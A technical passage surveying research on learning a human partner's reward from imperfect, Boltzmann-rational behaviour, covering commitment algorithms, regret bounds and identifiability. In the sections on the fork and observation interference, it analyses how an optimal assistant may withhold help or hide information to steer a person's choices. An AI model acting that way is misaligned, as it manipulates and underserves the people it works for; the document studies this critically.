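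In both environments, Algorithm 1's regret per episode fell notably as it played more episodes, and after only a few episodes it was well below the comparison method's. One comparison in Kleine Büning and colleagues' talk slides covers 30 episodes. The paper's curves are averages over five runs, and the paper doesn't give the values behind them, so they are better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size.

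The results suggest that a learner can make good progress without being able to create any environment it wants, since it can't do so in either test environment. They also fit the paper's broader conclusion that a demonstration in a new environment is generally more useful than another one in the same environment. They are weaker evidence for how Algorithm 1 chooses environments, because it differs from the comparison method both in the number of environments it sees and in how it picks one reward function from the feasible set. Adding a third learner that commits to a random new policy in every episode would show how much varying the environment helps without any planning.

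These simulated partners all responded perfectly, and the algorithm depends on it. Suppose the learner in the three-state example has already established that $r_1 + r_3 = 2r_2$ and $r_1 \geq r_3$. It repeats the commitment, and the partner mistakenly takes action 2 in state 3, so the learner infers that $r_3 \geq r_1$. Only constant rewards now satisfy all the inequalities, and since the algorithm discards those, it will keep drawing new vectors without finding a reward function to act on. For partners who make mistakes, Kleine Büning and colleagues replace the inequalities with Bayesian inference, in which an action that is unlikely under a reward function makes that function less probable but doesn't rule it out.

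## 2022: when the partner makes mistakes

In the second half of their analysis, Kleine Büning and colleagues drop the assumption that the partner always responds optimally. A single mistake by the partner can then rule out the true reward function, so the learner needs an inference method that tolerates mistakes. And even if the learner knows the reward function exactly, it can no longer plan as if it controlled both agents.

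### Inferring the reward and the partner's reliability together

Instead of a set of feasible reward functions, the learner now keeps a probability distribution over pairs $(r,\beta)$, a reward function and an inverse temperature. It starts with a prior for each and updates them by Bayes' rule. Let $\tau_i$ be the trajectory from episode $i$, in which the learner committed to $\pi^1_i$. After $t$ episodes, the posterior is

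$$\mathbb{P}(r,\beta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(r)\,\mathbb{P}(\beta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\;\prod_{(s,b)\in\tau_i} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q^{\star}_{\pi^1_i}(s,b;r)\right)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q^{\star}_{\pi^1_i}(s,b';r)\right)}$$

Each fraction is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational partner with this $r$ and $\beta$ takes the action the learner saw. The transition probabilities and the learner's own action probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they cancel. The denominator changes with $r$ and $\beta$, so it has to stay. Without it, if rewards are non-negative, a larger $\beta$ would seem to fit better whatever the partner did.

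The five-cell column from the first section shows how the two unknowns interact. Suppose the learner knows that one end holds a reward of 1, but not which end, and that $\beta$ is either 1 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. Over five episodes, it sees the partner step down from the centre cell four times and up once. A learner that used the hard inequalities would have rejected both ends.

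| Reward at | $\beta$ | Probability of these five choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 10 | 0.0788 | 55% |
| Bottom | 1 | 0.0397 | 28% |
| Top | 1 | 0.0237 | 17% |
| Top | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.3% |

The posterior probability of the bottom end is 83%. The learner would have put 99% on the bottom end if it had assumed $\beta = 10$, and only 63% if it had assumed $\beta = 1$, so it needs to estimate $\beta$ to know how much to trust the choices it sees. After 50 choices in the same proportions, the learner would put more than 99% on the first row.

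The method works with any behavioural model that has parameters to estimate, but if the model is wrong, the posterior can converge on the wrong reward function.

### Reliability and stakes look alike

The choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ and the Q-values only through their product, so someone who picks the better option 73% of the time may be a careful person with little at stake or a careless one with a lot at stake. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analyse this ambiguity in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that an observer who knows the overall size of the reward parameters can recover both the reward and the temperature, if the players don't choose uniformly at random and the observed play distinguishes all the reward's features. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ observations. An observer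 who assumes the wrong size gets estimates with the wrong scale, but still recovers the relative importance of the features.

Kleine Büning and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1, as they do for an optimal partner. This leaves some ambiguity, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the partner's choices either. Rewards of (2/3, 1/3, 0) with $\beta = 30$ predict exactly the same behaviour as (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) with $\beta = 60$, under every commitment. Both reward functions meet the restriction, so no amount of data can separate the two pairs, and their relative probability depends only on the prior.

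This is harmless for planning with either pair, since both rank all commitments in the same order. It matters slightly if the learner averages the two pairs, which gives (7/12, 1/3, 1/12) with $\beta = 45$. Under this average, the partner's choices are as consistent as if $\beta$ were an eighth higher than in either original pair, so the learner overestimates its partner's consistency.

### Algorithm 4

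In Maze-Maker, a reward function has 392 entries, so the learner can't calculate the posterior for every candidate. Algorithm 4 draws samples from it with the *Metropolis–Hastings* method, which walks from one candidate to the next and visits each region about as often as the posterior says it should. In each episode, the learner goes through these steps:

1. Commit to the current policy and observe a trajectory.
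2. Propose a new candidate close to the last one. The reward function moves to a neighbouring point on a grid of reward functions that sum to 1, and the new $\beta$ comes from a Gamma distribution.
3. Compare how well the new candidate and the last one fit the prior and all trajectories so far. Accept the new one if it fits better, and sometimes even if it fits worse. Otherwise, keep the last one.
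4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Average the sampled reward functions and the sampled values of $\beta$, and compute a commitment for these averages.

The prior is uniform over reward functions and exponential over $\beta$, so it favours lower values of $\beta$. The walk starts each episode where it ended in the previous one. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that moving in small steps on the grid was more efficient and robust than other ways of proposing candidates, such as drawing them from a Dirichlet distribution.

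The method takes a lot of computation. To evaluate one new reward function, the learner has to work out what the partner would have wanted to do under every past commitment, which means solving one planning problem for each episode so far. With 1,000 samples, the 30th episode alone would require solving 30,000 planning problems.

Planning with the average reward also loses information that matters when the partner knows more than the learner. Suppose the learner believes there is a 60% chance that a reward of 1 is behind the north door and a 40% chance that it is behind the south door, and $\beta = 10$. The average reward is then 0.6 behind the north door and 0.4 behind the south door. A partner acting on these averages would sometimes choose the south door and get about 0.58 on average, so the learner locks that door and expects 0.6. But the real partner knows where the reward is and would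 almost always get 1 if both doors were open. With the south door locked, they get it only if it is behind the north door.

Later episodes can correct this mistake, because a partner whose reward is in the south has no reason to go through the north door, and their hesitation shifts the posterior. But as in Algorithm 1, every commitment is greedy, so the learner never looks for this evidence.

### Planning for a partner who never errs

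Lemma 2 of the 2022 paper proves that if the partner responds optimally, the learner's half of the best pair of policies is the best possible commitment. Let $(\bar{\pi}^1,\bar{\pi}^2)$ be the best pair. Then, in every state,

$$\max_{\pi^1} V_{\pi^1,\pi^2(\pi^1)} \;\geq\; V_{\bar{\pi}^1,\pi^2(\bar{\pi}^1)} \;\geq\; V_{\bar{\pi}^1,\bar{\pi}^2} \;\geq\; \max_{\pi^1} V_{\pi^1,\pi^2(\pi^1)}$$

The best commitment is at least as good as the commitment $\bar{\pi}^1$. An optimal partner's response to $\bar{\pi}^1$ is at least as good as $\bar{\pi}^2$. No commitment gives a better result than the best pair. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all four are equal.

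The middle inequality fails if the partner makes mistakes, because their actual response to $\bar{\pi}^1$ may be worse than $\bar{\pi}^2$. Another commitment may then lead to fewer or less harmful mistakes.

### A fork where it pays to withhold help

Kleine Büning and colleagues show this with a small example. A human can take an outcome worth $x$ or enter a second room. Only the learner's action matters there, and it can give the human $y$ or nothing. Let $x = 2$, $y = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, and ignore discounting. The best pair of policies gets 2, because the human takes the first outcome. The learner's policy in that pair gives 1 in the second room, in case the human ends up there.

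| Learner's commitment in the second room | Chance that the human takes the 2 | Expected value from the fork | Value from the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | 73% | 1.731 | 1 |
| Grant 0 | 88% | 1.762 | 0 |

If the learner commits to granting nothing, the second room becomes less attractive, and the human enters it by mistake less often. About 15% of humans now get 2 instead of 1, which adds 0.150 to the average. The 12% who still enter the second room get 0 instead of 1, which subtracts 0.119. The learner's net gain from making the inferior option worse is about 0.03. Granting 1 only half of the time has a value of 1.726, which is lower than either commitment in the table.

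For these rewards, granting nothing is better if the human is reliable enough, with $\beta$ above about 0.88. At $\beta = 0.5$, granting nothing lowers the value from 1.62 to 1.46, because the human enters the second room too often for the threat to be worthwhile. At $\beta = 2$, it raises the value from 1.88 to 1.96. At $\beta = 5$, both values are within 0.01 of the joint optimum, so the choice hardly matters.

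The human also has to know about the commitment. If the learner grants nothing while the human expects 1, they still enter the second room 27% of the time and the average falls to 1.46. A learner that isn't sure its partner has understood the announcement would therefore risk 0.27 to gain 0.03.

A similar effect appears in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), where the assistant controls what the human sees. The human has to choose between two command-line flags, one of which is useless and the other worth either 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only says which flag is better. With $\beta = 1$, a human who reads in the manual that the better flag is worth 1 picks it 73% of the time. A human who reads the summary expects it to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. The human's choice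 is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the best assistant shows the summary and withholds the exact values.

Both examples depend on the Boltzmann rule's prediction that people make fewer mistakes when they think a mistake would have worse consequences. An assistant that acts on this prediction withholds help or information from the person it is supposed to serve, for a small average gain.

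### No commitment is best from every state

In the fork, the learner should commit to granting nothing if the human starts at the fork, and to granting 1 if they start in the second room. Granting 1 is better overall if more than about 3% of episodes start in the second room. Because the best commitment depends on how often episodes start in each place, the best-commitment value $V^*$ is defined for a particular distribution of starting states.

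A commitment that is at least as good as every other from every state is called *dominating*. Theorem 3 of the 2022 paper proves that there may be no dominating commitment if the partner picks each action with probability proportional to $f(Q)$, for any strictly increasing function $f$ with non-negative values. The Boltzmann rule is the case $f(Q) = e^{\beta Q}$. In the fork, granting nothing is better from the start if

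$$x\,\frac{f(x)}{f(x)+f(0)}\,\left(f(y)-f(0)\right) \;>\; y\,f(y)$$

Since $f$ is increasing, the fraction is at least 1/2, and $f(y)-f(0)$ is positive. The left side therefore grows without limit as $x$ increases, and the right side stays the same. For any such $f$ and any $y > 0$, some large enough $x$ makes it better to withhold $y$. A partner who acts completely at random is an exception, because their $f$ is constant and no threat can influence them.

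An ε-greedy partner can cause the same problem in a different way. Suppose the human can take 1 immediately or enter a second room, where the learner can offer a choice between gaining 2 and losing 17. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two actions, the human slips 10% of the time, so the offer is worth only $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 17 = 0.1$ on average. But the human plans as if they will never slip again, so they expect to gain 2 and head for the second room. Measured from the start, the average reward is 0.19 with the offer and 0.9 without it. Once the human is in the second room, however, making the offer is better, because it gives an average of 0.1 instead of 0.

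These results rule out *dynamic programming*, the standard way to solve such tasks. It works backwards from the end, finding the best action in each later state and keeping it fixed while solving the earlier ones. At the fork, it would fix the action of granting 1 in the second room before accounting for how this affects the human's first choice.

### Algorithm 2: two value functions

Algorithm 2 works backwards anyway, but accounts for the partner's mistakes. It stores two values for each state. $\hat{V}(s)$ is the value the partner plans with, which assumes that they will play perfectly from there on. $V(s)$ is the value the learner expects, given that they won't. The algorithm first computes how attractive each of the partner's actions looks to them and how likely they are to take it:

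$$\hat{Q}(s,a,b) = r(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\hat{V}(s'), \qquad \pi^2(b \mid s,a) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\hat{Q}(s,a,b)\right)$$

It then picks the learner's action with the highest expected $V$ under these probabilities. Finally, it updates $V(s)$ with the partner's likely choices and $\hat{V}(s)$ with their best choice, and repeats until the values stop changing.

Suppose the learner can send the human to a room worth 1.9 or to a junction with one exit worth 2 and one worth 0. In the best pair of policies, the learner sends the human to the junction. But with $\beta = 1$, the human gets only 1.76 there on average, so Algorithm 2 picks the room.

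In the fork, though, Algorithm 2 makes the same mistake as ordinary dynamic programming. In the second room, $V$ is 1 if the learner grants 1 and 0 otherwise, so the learner grants 1 and gets 1.731 instead of 1.762. The algorithm correctly predicts how the partner will respond to the final commitment, but doesn't account for how a different later action would change the partner's earlier choices. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may converge to a suboptimal commitment, and they give no bound on the loss.

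Algorithm 3 does the same for ε-greedy partners. A partner who forgets that they sometimes make mistakes plans with the wrong transition probabilities. Kleine Büning and colleagues compare this to the semi-autonomous car whose driver has false beliefs about accidents.

They compared both algorithms with a learner that announces its half of the best pair, using Maze-Maker and the random tasks with a known reward function. Algorithm 2 consistently earned more than this learner, with the largest advantage at low values of $\beta$ and almost none at $\beta = 20$. Algorithm 3 also did better at every positive $\varepsilon$ and equally well at $\varepsilon = 0$. So planning for mistakes helped. The tests don't show how much more the best commitment would have earned, because they didn't include it.

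### Learning from trajectories alone

The main experiment combines inference and planning. The partner is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, which the learner doesn't know. The learner sees only trajectories. After a minimum of two steps, each episode ends with probability 0.1 at every step. The comparison method also uses Bayesian inference, but all its trajectories come from the same random first commitment, so they show the partner in only one environment.

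In both test environments, Algorithm 4's average regret per episode over 10 runs fell as it played more episodes. The comparison method also improved with more trajectories, but much less. This test is fairer than the one with optimal partners, where the comparison method had only one response to learn from. Here both methods receive a new trajectory in every episode, so the number of trajectories can't explain the difference.

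The learner also manages with little data. The talk slides by Kleine Büning and colleagues show 30 episodes, which would contain roughly 300 of the partner's choices, fewer than the number of states in Maze-Maker. But a partner with $\beta = 10$ isn't very fallible. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the partner picks the worse one 27% of the time, and if they differ by 0.5, less than 1% of the time. Maze-Maker's rewards are worth 1, 2 and 3, so serious mistakes should be rare. The experiment doesn't test whether the learner can infer the reward from a much less reliable partner.

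### No regret bound for the fallible partner

Kleine Büning and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for a partner who makes mistakes, or even that the average regret goes to zero. For Algorithm 4, proving that the average regret goes to zero is impossible without further assumptions. Even if it has learned $r$ and $\beta$ exactly, when it plays the fork with Algorithm 2 it loses about 0.03 per episode compared with the best commitment, which adds up to 3 after 100 episodes and 305 after 10,000. This loss comes from the planning step, so better inference can't fix it.

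Later work has proved bounds for related problems, mostly by giving the learner more information. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, study a leader that announces a policy and a follower who responds by a version of the Boltzmann rule. The leader's regret is also measured against the best commitment and grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. However, the leader has its own reward function and observes its rewards, so it only has to infer the follower's reward. It also knows how reliable the follower is.

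The algorithm keeps every follower reward function that explains the observed choices reasonably well and plans for the most favourable one. The leader gets a high reward if this guess is right and learns from the follower's response if it is wrong. One term in the regret bound grows only logarithmically with $T$ but exponentially with the follower's reliability, so the guarantee can be weak for followers who are almost optimal.

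The detailed bound is for followers who care only about their immediate reward. Their choice at the fork doesn't depend on what the leader will do in the second room, so the leader can plan backwards. Chen and colleagues also have an algorithm for followers who plan ahead, but it has to search over complete policies, and they claim computational efficiency only for short-sighted followers in tasks with a linear structure.

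The short-sighted version would be hard to use without observing any rewards. As Chen and colleagues note, a short-sighted follower's choices don't change if all rewards in a state rise by the same amount. The choices therefore show which action is best in a state but not whether the state is worth entering.

Hebbar and Langbort (2024), in *Responding to Promises*, also prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for followers who use the Boltzmann rule. Their leader faces a sequence of followers of different types in a game without states. It knows every type's payoffs and reliability, and learns after each round which type it faced. Mistakes are useful here because a small change in the commitment changes a Boltzmann follower's response only slightly, whereas an optimal follower may switch to another action. This smoothness lets them also cover followers who respond to an average of the leader's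 last $B$ commitments instead of the current one, with regret of order $\sqrt{BT}$. Such a follower might be a better model of a person who judges an assistant by its record. At the fork, that person would take a while to believe a new threat.

Seeing only the follower's actions can make learning much harder, even if the follower never errs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves that in some games every learning algorithm has regret that grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, it can get regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ without knowing the payoffs in advance. These games allow any combination of payoffs, so the negative result doesn't rule out a good bound for agents who share a reward.

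| Work | What the leader observes | Follower | Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Büning and colleagues, Algorithm 4 | Trajectories, no rewards | Boltzmann-rational, reliability unknown | Best commitment | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Trajectories and its own rewards | Boltzmann-type, reliability known | Best commitment | About $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hebbar and Langbort | Follower's type, with all payoffs known | Boltzmann-type, reliability known | Best fixed commitment in hindsight | $\sqrt{T}$ |
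| *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* | Actions only | Optimal | Best commitment | Exponential regret in some games |

### Does it help to choose the environment?

The 2022 experiments left open whether a learner benefits from choosing its environments well or just from seeing many of them. The work on environment design by Kleine Buening and colleagues tests this directly. Their human expert acts alone and is again Boltzmann-rational in the Bayesian version of the method. In each round, the learner picks the environment $e$ that solves

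$$\max_{e}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[V^{\star}_{r,e} - V^{\pi}_{r,e}\right]$$

where the expectation is over the learner's current beliefs about the reward. The expression in brackets is the loss from using policy $\pi$ in environment $e$ when the reward function is $r$. The learner looks for the environment where even its best policy would lose the most because of its uncertainty. An impossible maze doesn't qualify, because nobody can do well there and the loss is close to zero.

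In the maze task with three goals, three chosen mazes were enough to locate all the goals, but three randomly generated ones were not. Some of the random mazes had no route to a goal, so the expert's behaviour there revealed nothing.

The researchers also tested an approximate version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Every learner saw 50 demonstrations in total. The table shows how well a policy trained on the inferred reward did in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

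| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and with Swimmer. With Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well, and most of the benefit came from variety. Some of Algorithm 4's advantage in 2022 therefore probably also came simply from changing the environment. The paper has no bound on cumulative regret because the learner in environment design isn't scored while it learns.

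### Preparing for an unknown partner

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) study the reverse case, where the learner is given the reward function during training but isn't told which partner it will meet. They measure regret much as Wang and colleagues do, against the best possible score with the same partner. To minimise worst-case regret, the training process keeps shifting the mix within a fixed population towards partners with whom the learner's regret is highest, instead of generating new teammates.

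They also bound the regret with new partners. If each new partner's policy differs from some training partner's by less than $\epsilon$, the worst-case regret exceeds the best achievable on the training set by less than $\epsilon H^2 \rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ the largest reward per step. This bound can be very loose. In their first experiment, a prisoner's dilemma with three rounds, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the largest payoff is 5, so the bound allows an increase of 22.5, although nobody can score more than 15. The worst-case regret rose only from 3.79 with the nine training partners to 4.35 with 512 new ones. A learner trained on an even mix of the nine training partners had a worst-case regret of 5.63 with the new ones, and one trained only with copies of itself had 9.65.

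In a cooking game in which two players deliver soups worth 20 points each, a learner trained to maximise its lowest score did better overall than one trained to minimise its highest regret. On a standard set of test partners, its worst-case regret was 118, compared with 187 for the regret-trained learner and 228 for the one trained on an even mix. On Villin and colleagues' own test partners, the regret-trained learner was slightly ahead, at 248 against 266, but the difference was within the margin of error. Training on regret is also less practical in a large game, because it requires estimating the best possible score with every partner.

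## 2018 to 2026: whether human errors hide or reveal the goal

In the 2022 model, the learner knows what kind of mistakes its partner makes and only has to estimate how often they happen. A learner with this knowledge can infer more about the goal from a fallible partner than from a perfect one, while a learner without it may be unable to infer anything about the goal.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

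Suppose the cart goes to the north room in every maze. The human may want to be there. Or they may want to avoid it but be so confused that they always do the opposite of what they want. Or they may want nothing and be following a habit. A learner that knows nothing about how the human turns wishes into actions can't rule out any of these explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise with a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ explains the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy $\pi$, every reward function is part of some pair that explains it, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. New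 mazes shrink the feasible set when the partner is optimal, but they need not when the planner is unknown, since a planner can contain a separate habit for every maze.

Acting cautiously doesn't protect the learner either. Whatever policy it picks, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and compare the intended pair, the one we would consider reasonable, with four others:

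| Planner | Reward function | Why the cart goes north |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every move is its own reward |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every move is a mistake |
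| Does what the intended planner would do for the opposite reward | The intended reward with its sign reversed | The person hates the north room and plans backwards |

A program for any of the first three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines. Any other pair that explains the behaviour also contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it, so no explanation can be much simpler than these three. The fourth pair is the intended pair with two minus signs added, so they are about equally complex.

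The claim that the intended pair is much more complex than the first three is a weaker part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account of human bias has to contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. But the shortest available explanation can still be long, as may be true of the laws of physics. If people really do have goals and plan for them, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain both the goals and the planning. However, a program that only has to predict behaviour doesn't need one part labelled as the goal and another as the errors.

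Explanations that are "about equally complex" can still differ greatly in prior probability. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. So a simplicity prior could favour the intended pair over the habit, or the other way round. It is less likely to help distinguish the intended pair from the one with the reversed reward, because a program that looks for the largest number is as short as one that looks for the smallest.

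Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable, but only if the learner has some *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think observation can't supply these. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. In a one-step choice, reversing the signs of both the reward and $\beta$ leaves the partner's behaviour unchanged. The 2022 algorithm excludes this possibility only because its prior gives negative $\beta$ zero probability.

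Learning the planner from data is also hard. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that even a single, well-defined bias can be undetectable. The proof covers people who are learning which arm of a bandit is best and who misrecord some of the rewards. For example, someone who records a quarter of their wins as losses will treat an arm that wins 80% of the time like one that wins 60%. An observer who sees only their actions can't distinguish them from an unbiased person with a worse arm.

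Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. They usually assume that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The 2022 model also relies on it. Researchers can infer beliefs more easily if they know the reward. For instance, a player serving in a match presumably gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

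### What a mistake reveals

Suppose rooms A, B and C are worth 2, 1.5 and 0 in total, and the learner offers them two at a time. An optimal partner's choices show only the order of the rooms, unless the learner offers lotteries between them. A Boltzmann-rational partner with $\beta = 1$ picks A over B 62% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. For such a partner,

$$\ln\frac{\text{probability of choosing A}}{\text{probability of choosing B}} = \beta\,(Q_A - Q_B)$$

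The two percentages give 0.5 and 1.5, so B lies three quarters of the way from C to A. The learner can work this out without knowing $\beta$, because $\beta$ cancels in the ratio.

When the partner almost never makes mistakes, its choices reveal little about how much better A is than B. With $\beta = 20$, for example, it picks B only about once in 22,000 choices. Very frequent mistakes also make the difference hard to estimate, because they add noise. If the learner knows $\beta$, a choice is most informative about the size of the difference when the partner picks the better option about 92% of the time. At 62%, the learner needs about seven times as many choices for the same precision, and at 99.995% it needs almost a hundred times as many.

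Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove how much this helps in a game without states. The leader has $m$ actions and wants to infer the payoffs of a follower with a Boltzmann-type response. If the leader sees the follower's full response probabilities, $m$ suitable commitments are enough, however many actions the follower has. With ten actions each, there are 100 unknown payoffs. Each response reveals nine differences between the follower's expected payoffs, so ten responses determine 90 numbers. The remaining ten are constants, one per leader action, that never affect what the follower does.

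If the leader sees only one sampled action per round, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{m\,\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}$$

rounds to reach an average error of $\epsilon/\beta$ in the payoff differences with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any action. Earlier algorithms for optimal followers can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

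The formula also shows the limit of this advantage, because $\rho$ becomes tiny as the follower approaches perfect play. Wu and colleagues suggest the leader mix its commitment with a random one whenever the follower keeps choosing the same action. This helped in their simulated games, but the results still got worse as $\beta$ increased further. They assume the leader knows $\beta$, and cite human experiments that estimate it at between 4 and 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 8$, a person choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 69% of the time.

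Wu and colleagues' leader knows its own payoffs, so it doesn't need these constants. A learner that can't see the joint reward may need them, as with the short-sighted followers in the previous section. For example, if the learner opens one of two floors and the partner then picks a room on that floor, the learner can find out which floor is better only by letting the partner choose the floor too.

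*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) extends this approach to a follower who has a continuous range of actions. The leader infers the follower's costs, and the follower again responds by a Boltzmann-type rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a learner that knows only that the human's average regret goes to zero can generally infer just the human's preferred action in each state. If the human instead follows a Boltzmann-type rule, the learner can bound the largest error in its estimate of the reward, and the bound depends on how often the human visited each state.

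### An ambiguity that does no harm

A Boltzmann-rational partner's choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the Q-values, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes none of their responses. The value of every commitment doubles, so the best one stays the best. Suppose the rewards in the fork from the previous section change from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, and $\beta$ changes from 1 to 0.5. The value of granting the smaller reward rises from 1.731 to 3.462 and the value of granting nothing rises from 1.762 to 3.524, so the learner should still grant nothing.

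Someone with the opposite reward whose planning is also reversed behaves identically. Rescaling the reward costs the learner nothing, but reversing it changes the sign of every commitment's value, so a learner that infers the wrong sign chooses the worst commitment as if it were the best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a learner can even assume the wrong $\beta$ and still rank policies correctly, because the inferred reward compensates for the error. A learner at the fork that assumes $\beta = 2$ instead of 1 infers rewards of 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 1. It still has to plan with the same wrong $\beta$, though. If someone corrects $\beta$ to 1 but keeps the inferred rewards, the learner underestimates the partner's reliability and grants 1, and so loses 0.03 per episode. The inferred reward also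 can't compensate for the error if its scale is fixed in advance.

### Bounding the damage without a model of the errors

The learner can also avoid modelling the errors and let the guarantee depend on how much value the errors lose. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) study a person who picks an option $x_t$ from a set $X_t$ in each round. Each option $x$ has $n$ features, and its value is the weighted sum $c^*\cdot x$, where the learner doesn't know the weights $c^*$. The learner guesses the weights, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the best option in the set under this guess. Afterwards the learner sees the set and the person's pick, but no reward.

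The benchmark is the person's own choices, so the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c^*\cdot\left(x_t - \hat{x}_t\right)$$

If the person always chooses optimally, this regret is at most of order $n\ln T$. If they don't, let $\Delta_T$ be the total value they lose through their own mistakes. The bound is then

$$R_T = O\left(n\ln T + \sqrt{\Delta_T\,n\ln T}\right)$$

The method searches for weights under which the person's choices look good. In the film example from the section on coactive learning, suppose the user picks film B, with features (0, 2), when film C, with features (2, 2), is also available. If the learner's current guess at the weights is (1, 2), B is worth 4 and C is worth 6, so the choice counts as an error of 2. The learner shifts its guess to reduce such errors. Because the person's fallibility is unknown, the method runs about $\ln T$ copies of the algorithm with different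 learning rates and relies more on those that have done well.

Suppose the person loses 0.1 per round on average, however long the task lasts, and there are ten features. Ignoring constants, the bound gives:

| Rounds | Value the person loses | Bound on the learner's regret against the person | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 400 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 3,900 | 0.004 |

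The learner is therefore no-regret against this person, even though the person never improves. To get its regret against the best option in each round, we have to add the person's own losses:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_{x\in X_t} c^*\cdot x - c^*\cdot\hat{x}_t\right) = \Delta_T + R_T$$

Against this benchmark, the bound on the loss per round falls to a limit of 0.1, so the learner will eventually do about as well as the person but may not do better. It can do better if the person's errors are random slips that cancel out, in which case $R_T$ is negative. But Sakaue and colleagues point out that if the person picks an option worth nothing every time, the learner finds out nothing about the weights.

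In coactive learning, the slack term makes the bound grow linearly with the user's errors, whereas here the errors enter through a square root. This apparent improvement depends on the easier benchmark, since adding $\Delta_T$ back makes the dependence linear again.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) has a similar bound for a learner with a list of possible reward functions. Each has a weight, which rises when the learner's outputs would have scored badly under that function and falls when the demonstrator's would have. Because the weights can't exceed a fixed total $W$, a reward function with initial weight $w_0$ satisfies

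$$\hat{R} \;\leq\; \frac{\ln(W/w_0) + R\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\eta}}{\ln(1+\eta)}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the learner's regret from the time it first considers this function, $R$ is the demonstrator's regret over the same period, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner's regret is at most about 1.1 times the demonstrator's, plus a constant. This regret is measured against the best outputs, so a demonstrator who errs at a constant rate again leaves the learner with a bound that grows linearly.

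Neither method has a partner who responds to the learner. In the cart task, a learner that only matched what the human would choose could still miss the benefit of locking a useless door.

### How far a wrong model misleads

Most learners assume a model of the partner's errors, and that model will be wrong to some degree. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 10$. On random tasks and in a driving task, using the wrong model did far more damage than the bias. In one gridworld, a person walked to a reward at the bottom because they were too short-sighted to notice the one at the top. The learner concluded that the bottom reward couldn't be much smaller than the top one.

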